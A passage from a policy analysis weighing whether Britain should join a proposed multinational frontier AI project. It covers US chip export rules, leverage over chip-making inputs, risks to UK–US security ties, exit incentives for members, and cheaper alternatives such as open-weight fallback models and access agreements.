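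Britain doesn't own Arm either. The company names Japan's SoftBank as its controlling shareholder, with a stake of about 86%, according to Simply Wall St's investor page *Arm Holdings plc*. The page values Arm at $469 billion, so SoftBank's stake would cost about $400 billion, seven times Britain's share of Leicht's project. British export law could restrict technology transfers from Arm's Cambridge offices, but SoftBank would have good reason to resist because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

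### American chip policy towards allies in 2026

In 2026 the US government considered tight controls on chip sales to allies, but by early December it had not imposed them on Britain. In January it made some sales to China easier by announcing that it would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In the same week, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States for customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A British buyer could avoid the tariff by having chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

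In March the Commerce Department drafted a much broader rule. Companies would have needed American permission for almost all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). For exports of more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026). Britain's share of Leicht's three million chips would be about 340,000, so Britain could have faced those conditions even if it bought its chips separately.

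The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the draft as preliminary. But it shows that American officials have considered using chip sales to get concessions from allies, whereas the Biden administration's January 2025 rule had largely exempted the closest ones.

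A narrower rule took effect on 19 November. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Britain is not on the list. Sellers now also need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. A project that served no Chinese customers could easily stay within that limit.

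The rule's treatment of Singapore is more worrying for a joint project. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for certain US-related parties. An American cloud company can therefore still get chips for a Singapore data centre without the new licence, while a Singaporean company needs one. If the US applied the same rule to Britain, American cloud companies could keep expanding their British sites while a joint project waited for a licence.

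The US government could also stop Nvidia's sales to the project within hours, without changing any general rule, by sending the company an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

### The threat to withhold chip-making inputs

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, members would restrict supplies that the American AI industry needs, such as EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. He hopes the threat alone would deter Washington from blocking sales.

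Leicht argues that Washington would want to stop the chip sales, because a government willing to restrict frontier models would be unlikely to let a foreign project buy the chips to build its own. American officials have made sales to China easier for fear that a ban would push it to develop better chips, but they have less reason to fear that from Europe. They might instead dismiss the project as hopeless and let Nvidia sell to it. Leicht expects the danger to grow as the project starts to succeed, when it would have the most to lose.

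He also assumes that members control enough of the supply chain to hurt the United States, which is true only if the right countries join. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. That group would leave out Korea's memory makers and Japan's materials suppliers, so the threat would depend mainly on ASML and its European suppliers. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off an essential part.

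Another weakness is that stopping deliveries of EUV machines would mostly slow expansion a year or more later, because factories could keep using the machines they already have. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work faster, but most of the machines that matter are in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC makes chips for European carmakers and would make the project's chips too, so disrupting its factories would also disrupt the supply that members were trying to protect.

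Withholding exports would cost the Netherlands sales and tax revenue from its most valuable company, while Britain would lose little because it has little to withhold. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc restrict trade with a country that uses economic coercion if a qualified majority of member states approves. But the procedure takes months, and governments would face heavy lobbying throughout. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy already weakens its bargaining power.

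Leicht's partial answer is to win over Nvidia. The company needs memory and newly made chips, wants a wide range of customers, and has had more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic. If the threat worried Nvidia enough, the company might persuade the White House to leave the project alone. Members would be asking only for sales to continue, which is easier to grant than a change in American domestic policy.

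Nvidia may be a less useful ally than when Leicht wrote in June. Jensen Huang, its longtime chief executive, resigned in November, and his departure heightened concern about China's access to the company's chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The new export rule followed within days. Nvidia still has a strong commercial interest in selling to allies, but it may now have less influence.

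Brookings opposes using these supplies as a threat because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It would rather make both sides' dependence more visible to encourage restraint. Leicht himself calls the shield "a highly risky bet", since leverage used to protect the project could not also secure access to American models. His plan makes most sense if that access has already become unreliable.

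A project could reduce its exposure to an export ban without threatening anyone by buying chips early, because chips that had already arrived would still work. But chips improve, so spreading the purchases over four years could give the project about 55% more computing power than buying them all at the start. Data centres also might not be ready to use an early stockpile.

### What Britain could lose

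Brookings expects that Washington might use tariffs, conditions on chips and security relationships to discourage countries from joining a middle-power effort. Britain is unusually exposed because its intelligence agencies and nuclear deterrent depend on close cooperation with the United States.

GCHQ and America's National Security Agency have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s. The US also relies on British intelligence, so a complete break would hurt both countries, but the US could withhold particular reports with little harm to itself. In March 2025 it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing the country to negotiate with Russia. Britain is a much closer partner, but the suspension showed that the Trump administration would use intelligence as leverage.

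Britain's nuclear deterrent relies on American support over the long term. Britain builds the submarines and warheads, and a prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But the Trident missiles come from a shared pool in the US state of Georgia and return there for maintenance. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, judged in 2014 that the force would probably last months rather than years if American cooperation ended completely. Even a small chance of losing that cooperation would matter more to most prime ministers than a better AI model.

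AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, would give Washington another way to apply pressure. Britain and Australia are developing a new nuclear-powered submarine that uses American technology, and the three countries also cooperate on military AI. Australia is more exposed than Britain because it plans to buy American submarines before the new ones are ready, so it might be one of the easiest members for Washington to pull away from the project.

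No public evidence shows that American officials have threatened any of these defence arrangements over AI. Smaller penalties are more plausible, such as slower licences, less investment in data centres or another attempt to withhold unreleased models from AISI. Washington has already threatened severe trade penalties over a much smaller matter, Britain's 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies, which raises about £800 million a year (ITPro, *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*). In August, after the Trump administration said its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

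### The US–UK technology agreement

Britain and the United States signed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The text of the deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, calls the two countries each other's "most trusted security and defense partners" and covers joint AI research, common standards, quantum technology and nuclear energy. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal. That is almost three-quarters of what Britain would pay into Leicht's project over four years.

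The deal depended on "substantive progress" in a wider trade agreement, according to ITPro. The US suspended the deal in December 2025 after pressing for concessions on trade outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The disputes concerned digital taxes, online safety law and British restrictions on American farm products.

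Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides were still stuck on the tax and online safety in late October, according to Kirkwood. Companies have also abandoned some of their investment pledges. So the agreement gives Britain few firm benefits that it could lose by joining a middle-power project. But the government still wants to save the agreement, and ministers may be reluctant to provoke Washington while talks continue.

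The government was already cautious before Andy Burnham became prime minister. Days earlier, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

### Pax Silica

Britain has signed the Pax Silica Declaration, the founding text of an American-led initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and infrastructure that AI needs. It was one of seven countries to sign when the initiative began in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and by August there were 25 signatories. The Foreign Office told Parliament in January that Britain had made no financial contribution (Howell, *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, 2026).

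The declaration may not leave Britain free to join a rival project. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, so American officials could apply the same words to a joint frontier model. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

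Most of the countries that might build a joint model have also signed the Pax Silica declaration. They include Australia, Japan and South Korea, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). If Washington objected to the project, it would have to confront many of its partners at once, but this would protect Britain only if the others refused to back down.

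Pax Silica gives Britain a place in discussions but no guaranteed supply of chips, and membership has brought little protection from chip controls. Singapore and Israel both signed at the launch. Singapore became subject to the new licence requirement less than a year later. Under the November rule, Israel's chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and need a separate approval to avoid disruption. Britain has kept better access than either, probably because Washington sees less risk that chips sent there will reach China.

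### When a member would leave

A member might join a project in good faith and later find that an American offer is worth more than staying. Leicht thinks Washington could offer Britain large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. If Britain accepted, the other members would lose its money and staff, and might start to doubt one another.

A simplified example shows how the founding agreement could affect that choice. Suppose Britain has reached the halfway point and still owes about £21 billion of its £42.5 billion. The remaining figures are invented:

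- A successful project would be worth £120 billion to Britain, including its shares, and has a 40% chance of success.
- American pressure would cost Britain £10 billion if it stayed.
- Washington offers a package worth £30 billion if Britain leaves.
- Britain could sell its shares for £10 billion on the way out.

With no penalty for leaving, the two choices are worth

staying: 0.4 × £120 billion − £21 billion − £10 billion = £17 billion,

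leaving: £30 billion + £10 billion = £40 billion.

The next table adds three commitment devices one at a time. Under the first, Britain has already put £15 billion of its remaining contribution into a fund and cannot withdraw it. Under the second, members that leave also lose their shares, and under the third they must also pay a £5 billion penalty.

| Rules for members | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
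|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | £17 billion | £40 billion | Leave |
| £15 billion locked in | £32 billion | £40 billion | Leave |
| Money locked in and shares forfeited | £32 billion | £30 billion | Stay |
| Money locked in, shares forfeited and £5 billion penalty | £32 billion | £25 billion | Stay |

Locking in money makes staying more attractive because Britain can no longer save that money by leaving. Together, the three devices lower the minimum chance of success at which Britain would stay from 59% to 34%. But if another member left and the chance of success fell from 40% to 30%, staying would be worth only £20 billion and Britain would leave too. Washington could also persuade Britain to leave by raising its offer above £37 billion.

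The same figures help explain why Britain might never join. At the start it would have the full £42.5 billion left to pay, so joining would be worth

0.4 × £120 billion − £42.5 billion − £10 billion = −£4.5 billion.

If Britain could get the £30 billion American package by staying out, it would do much better outside the project. Stricter exit rules would reassure its partners but make joining riskier for Britain, which could be trapped in a project that was failing for technical reasons. Members could reduce that risk by releasing the locked-in money in stages as the project met agreed technical targets.

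Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computing facilities in advance, in a form that a defector could not easily reclaim. Promises of future payments would be weaker, because a new government could reverse them. Courts would also struggle to collect a penalty from a state that refused to pay. Money held in a joint account, or chips in another member's data centre, would be more reliable security.

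Brookings would instead give countries more reason to stay. They would keep their access to shared computers, models and each other's public contracts only while they contributed. They could still work with American companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets or compromise the coalition's security. This would especially help Britain, which could join without giving up all American investment.

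### Why Britain might join anyway

Another cut in access could change Britain's calculation. Suppose it made ministers stop trusting foreign suppliers, so that they valued owning a model at £180 billion and American promises at half their face value. Joining would then be worth £19.5 billion and staying out £15 billion, so Britain would join even though the project was no cheaper and no more likely to succeed.

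Leicht thinks countries might reconsider after "another Fable episode or two" and points to how quickly Canada's relationship with the United States deteriorated. The coalition could admit latecomers at a higher price. By waiting, Britain could learn more about American intentions, but it would have less influence over where the computers went and how members shared the model.

Some British and European analysts already see a lasting change. The Centre for European Reform (2026), a London think tank, considers the special relationship "severely damaged" and wants Britain and the EU to rethink their security together. It also warns that EU governments may hesitate to offer Britain better terms if they expect a future Reform UK government to cancel them. Partners in a joint AI project would have the same doubt, so Britain might have to lock in more money than they do to convince them that it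 would stay.

Britain can sometimes join a European project without damaging its relations with Washington. In July 2026 it joined nine other countries, including France, Germany and Ukraine but not the United States, in a coalition to develop defences against ballistic missiles (Bundesregierung, *Joint Declaration on the Establishment of the Integrated Anti-Ballistic Missile Coalition*, 2026). The precedent is limited, because Washington has long wanted Europe to do more for its own defence but has no similar reason to want a competitor to OpenAI.

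Closer cooperation with the EU could also give Britain more influence over chip supplies. At their November summit, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on economic security, covering export controls and supply chains. Britain has agreed to keep its measures consistent with the EU's on any supply chain where they cooperate, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. The trade association also warns that a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI could shut out British suppliers. Britain would want that settled before it committed billions to a European-led project.

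The project's need for American chips could make it easier for Washington to accept, because much of the money spent on chips and data centres would go to American companies. Members could present the project as a back-up for essential services, continue to buy American models and keep working within Pax Silica. Britain could also start as a paying customer with guaranteed access but no vote.

Britain would find it much harder to avoid a breach with Washington if the project adopted Leicht's coercion shield. Washington would probably treat every full member as a party to the threat to withhold inputs, including Britain, which has few of its own. Britain could ask for an exemption, but its partners would then bear the risk of a trade fight while Britain kept its American defence ties. If they dropped the threat to keep Britain in, the project would have to rely on early chip purchases and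 Nvidia's wish to sell.

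## Alternatives to a joint frontier model

Britain could reduce the damage from losing access to American models without helping to build a rival to them. How well each option works depends on whether American models stay on sale, access stops for a few weeks, as it did in June 2026, or Washington withholds the best models for years. Most options cost far less than the £42.5 billion Britain would pay into Leicht's project but offer much less protection against a long cut-off.

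### Access agreements

Under an access agreement, Britain would give an American developer something it needs in return for a promise that Britain can use the developer's models. Coleman and Lawrence, writing for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, want the AI Taskforce to make guaranteed long-term access its central mission and to secure it by the end of this parliament. Britain would mainly offer sites and electricity for data centres. American developers are short of both, and of places where voters will tolerate more building.

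Leicht explained to 80,000 Hours how such a deal might work. The host country would offer a site of about a gigawatt (GW), half of Britain's present data-centre capacity, that could open within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise "access parity", meaning any model on general sale in the United States would also go on sale in the host country. He did not think any existing deal included such a promise.

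Britain would struggle to keep its side of the bargain, because its data centres take an average of 34 months to open. Coleman and Lawrence also cite a Carnegie estimate that a 100 MW data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America. If the American site is worth $10 billion, the British one is worth $1.9 billion less, so ten British sites (1 GW) would need concessions of about $19 billion (£14 billion) over their lifetimes to match American ones. A developer that could not find enough sites at home would accept smaller concessions.

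A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI cannot bind the US government, and either company would obey an export order, as Anthropic did in June. Turobov (2025) points out in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that American export controls, sanctions rules and cloud companies' terms of use all permit ending foreign access.

Leicht answers that the contract would give the company a reason to lobby. A developer with billions of dollars of chips in Britain would ask the White House for an exemption so that it could keep using them. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government because the government can reopen its agreements over unrelated disputes, as it did when it brought food standards into talks on the Tech Prosperity Deal.

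Some evidence suggests that companies can help. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited AISI's renewed access to unreleased models to talks between ministers and technology executives at a summit with King Charles. But when a reporter asked how long the access would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

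Access parity would not have helped in June, because Anthropic withdrew Fable from American customers as well as British ones. Leicht accepts this, but sees parity as insurance against Washington letting American businesses use a model while keeping it from foreign ones. It would not cover models like Mythos, which developers give only to approved organisations. For those, he expects allies to have to meet American standards on cyber security and ties to China. Britain could prepare now by getting its banks, utilities and public bodies ready to meet those standards.

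Access agreements are most useful while American models remain on sale. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes a cut-off from two milder risks: suppliers might raise prices, or they might run short of computing power and serve other customers first. Using several suppliers limits price rises, and reserving capacity by contract helps in a shortage. For some protection against a cut-off, Britain could ask for the right to take over the chips at the British site and run another model on them. Developers might refuse, and American export rules might still apply, but the chips would already be in Britain.

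### Verification technology

Coleman and Lawrence also want Britain to develop technology that the great powers would need. Their main example is equipment to verify any agreement the United States and China might reach to slow AI development. Each government would worry that the other was secretly training new models or hiding chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes one method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. A register that gives every advanced chip a unique identity would make it harder to hide chips from these checks.

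Under Coleman and Lawrence's proposal, AISI could lead the research. The government would buy the most promising hardware from companies such as Amodo, in Sheffield, and let British firms test their products in critical infrastructure. The proposal fits Kendall's aim of making Britain an indispensable partner.

The equipment would give Britain influence only if the United States and China both wanted an agreement. China might distrust devices from a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the United States could build its own. Publishing the design would make the equipment easier to trust, but then anyone could copy it. The research is still worth funding because it is cheap compared with building models and could make a valuable agreement possible, though the equipment would not keep a hospital's software running during a cut-off.

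### Fallback capacity

The most direct protection against an interruption is to keep a good open-weight model on computers in Britain. Coleman and Lawrence recommend this for critical public services, science and national security work.

The best open-weight models are now roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI says the average lag of four months is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October.

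A downloaded model falls further behind the frontier until someone releases a better open-weight model. The AI engineer Sebastian Raschka found that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model in his comparison, but its lag had grown to 93 days.

These figures may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

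The leading open-weight models are Chinese. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, an American alternative, was 175 days behind them when it came out. A Chinese developer could have trained hidden weaknesses into its model, so AISI would need to test the model before a public service relied on it. Leicht warns that Chinese companies might also stop releasing their best models.

Downloading such a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, its similarly large predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on a single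 server scores 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it. A hospital with one server of its own would therefore get a much weaker model than the four-month figure suggests.

A shared national system would still be affordable. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, and each of those parameters requires about two operations. If an H100 ran at 10% of its peak speed, it would produce

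0.1 × 9.89 × 10^14 ÷ (2 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 475 tokens per second.

Five thousand such chips could serve about 47,000 people or software agents at once, at 50 tokens per second each. Renting them would cost $66 million to $131 million (£50 million to £100 million) a year at the prices assumed earlier. In an emergency, Isambard-AI could provide the same capacity if ministers moved its current users off the machine. That would cover selected critical services but not the whole economy, and large companies would have to arrange their own back-up.

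Switching models also takes preparation. Software built around one model has instructions, tools and safety checks adjusted to that model's behaviour. A replacement may format its answers differently, refuse different requests or make new kinds of mistakes. Each service needs realistic test cases, a version of its software that works with the replacement, and staff who have practised the change. Hospitals would also need to check that the replacement was safe for patients. Project SAIL, an industry taskforce, wants government guidance to require fallbacks for public services that depend on hosted frontier models, starting with healthcare, according to ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*.

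With that preparation, most services could get through an interruption of several weeks with a slightly worse model. Cyber defence would suffer more. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75, according to IT之家. If the cut-off lasted years, Britain would depend on other countries continuing to release good open models. If those releases stopped, British developers could adapt the last one available, but they would gradually fall behind.

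### A fast follower

Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that middle powers have no good strategic reason to build a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the US government keeps the best models to itself, and those models determine who wins economic and military competition, second-best models will not solve the problem. If the best models stay on sale, importing them is cheaper and gives better results than building a follower.

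He also doubts that a follower could keep up. A developer that did all its own research would spend nearly as much as the leaders to reach the same level later. A follower could spend less by copying the leaders, partly through distillation, but it would need access to their models. If Washington restricted access to frontier models, this approach would stop working just when the country needed it. The leaders would also have better coding agents to speed up their research.

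Leicht's argument leaves out the case in which access stops for only a few weeks. A model several months old would keep most services running until it returned. Leicht himself suggests in *Import Imperatives* that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback. But Britain can already download an open-weight model without paying to develop it. A follower model controlled by Britain or its allies would be worth the extra money only if ministers were unwilling to rely on Chinese models or expected the supply of open-weight models to end.

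A follower would also be of some use during a longer cut-off. The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind without distillation. A model that far behind could still summarise medical records or check invoices, though it would be a poor defence against a hostile state with frontier tools. Leicht is therefore right about national security but too pessimistic about ordinary public services.

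Leicht acknowledges that followers also slightly weaken American developers' bargaining power, because customers can threaten to switch, and that they let governments and companies train models on sensitive data without showing it to a foreign supplier. But Chinese open-weight models already provide much of this. A British team would also gain skills that are harder to get by downloading someone else's model and that would be useful if Britain later joined a frontier project. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) proposes a national open-source AI laboratory, which could build some of those skills without having to match each new American model.

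The cost depends on how closely the follower tries to track the leaders. Z.ai, which makes the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, spent $216 million on research compute in the period covered by its stock-market filing. A British follower would probably need more, because training has become more expensive and American developers are making distillation harder. It might also have trouble earning the money back. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* calls the fast-follower business model unstable because the cost of computing power keeps rising.

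Governments could do harm by protecting a follower too much. Leicht warns that they might push hospitals and businesses to use a weaker product, or delay buying better models because the national project always seemed to need another year. He would give followers limited support and end it if they became a drain on public money.

The US government might also object. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open-weight follower four months behind would give American developers only four months to sell each model before a free alternative appeared. It would also give criminals the same capabilities. A follower that shared its weights only within a group of allies would largely avoid these problems, but it would lose the outside users and developers that an open model attracts.

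### An American-led partnership

In a paper written in 2024 and released in 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier models together, training them at a few heavily protected sites. Belfield argues that this would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or to one state. The project would start with a pilot, add funding if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

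He assumes that computing power will remain the main source of progress. On the trends he used, the largest training run could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, after total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Most companies could not afford that alone, so they would have a reason to join. He accepts that better algorithms would weaken his case. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that companies may not need a government partnership to stay at the frontier.

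Britain would get chips more easily than in a middle-power project, but it would still depend on the US government, which cut off Fable. It would be protected only if it could run its own copy of each model. American officials refused to exempt G7 allies in June, so they would probably be reluctant to agree to that.

The closest existing arrangement is the defence partnership with the US that Burnham announced in September. It brings together Britain's Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Department of War's digital and AI office to deliver compatible military systems faster, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The partnership could build trust and shared security standards, but it does not give Britain a share in any frontier model.

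### Putting adoption first

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* makes a similar case for Europe, comparing it to 19th-century America and Germany, which were large enough to make good use of technology in which Britain led. RUSI's deployment proposal rests on the same idea. Britain's market is much smaller than Europe's, but Britain doesn't need to own a model to make its health service or law firms more productive.

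Project SAIL estimates that AI adoption could be worth £75 billion to Britain by 2035. This figure may be optimistic, because executives at Microsoft, Cisco, BT and the data-centre company Nscale back the report, and their companies would sell much of the technology. Still, adoption can start immediately, and most of the spending would produce benefits whichever country built the model.

For many jobs, a slightly older model is good enough. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that frontier access matters most where a small gap creates a weakness or an advantage that grows over time, as in national security and markets where the leading firm takes most of the business. Financial trading is one example, and it matters more to Britain than to most countries. Ministers could seek frontier access mainly for these fields and let other users choose models by price and reliability.

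Adoption also makes a cut-off more expensive. If a new model raised British output by 1%, losing that gain for a year would cost about £30 billion, ten times the loss in the earlier example of a 0.1% gain. Coleman and Lawrence therefore consider adoption only a small part of the Taskforce's job. Public services that made fallback plans as they adopted AI would not have to rebuild their software in a crisis.

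### Cost, time and protection

The table compares the main options with a joint frontier model. The costs are rough.

| Option | Cost to Britain | Time before it helps | If models stay on sale | If access stops for weeks | If the best models are withheld for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Up to £14 billion per GW over the sites' lifetimes | About 3 years for a new site | More reliable supply | Little protection | Little protection |
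| Open-weight fallback | £50–100 million a year for 5,000 chips, plus software changes | Months | Cheap and private use | Good for most services | Fair, if others keep releasing models |
| Fast follower | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year or more | Probably 1–3 years | Skills and some bargaining power | Good, but costs more than downloading | Fair for ordinary services, poor for security |
| American-led partnership | Unknown, possibly billions a year | Years or decades | Early access and shared research | Good only if Britain holds a copy | Good only if Britain holds a copy |
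| Adoption first | Mostly private spending | Immediately | The largest economic gain | None without a fallback | None without a fallback |
| Joint frontier model | £42.5 billion over four years | At least 2 years after launch | Little extra benefit | Good once the model exists | The best protection, if the project succeeds |

Leicht thinks a joint project could produce a basic model within months of its first computers starting work and a frontier model about two years after launch. Even if he is right, Britain would need a fallback until then. The fallback's computers could later run the joint model, so the money spent on them would not be wasted.

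Britain can combine adoption, open-weight fallbacks and access agreements without giving anything up. An access agreement could supply part of the fallback by requiring the developer to reserve some chips at its British site for emergencies. Verification research could proceed alongside all three. This would combine three of the four approaches Chatham House describes: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower and hedging between suppliers. The fourth is sharing sovereignty with other countries.

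Adding a joint frontier project would be harder. American developers might offer worse terms to a country that was funding a competitor, and a threat to withhold chip-making equipment could end an access agreement. An American-led partnership would compete with a middle-power project for the same researchers and chips, and Britain would struggle to join both unless the US government agreed.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, suggests doing these things in sequence. Middle powers would first pool their bargaining strengths, such as Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory and British security expertise, to negotiate access to American models. The essay recognises that ASML's monopoly has given Europe very little leverage so far, because Washington can retaliate over defence, finance and trade. A coalition would have more to bargain with, though the United States might still persuade its members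 to leave one by one. If that happened, they would find out before spending $500 billion. If they held together but still couldn't get reliable access, they could use the same coalition to build a model.
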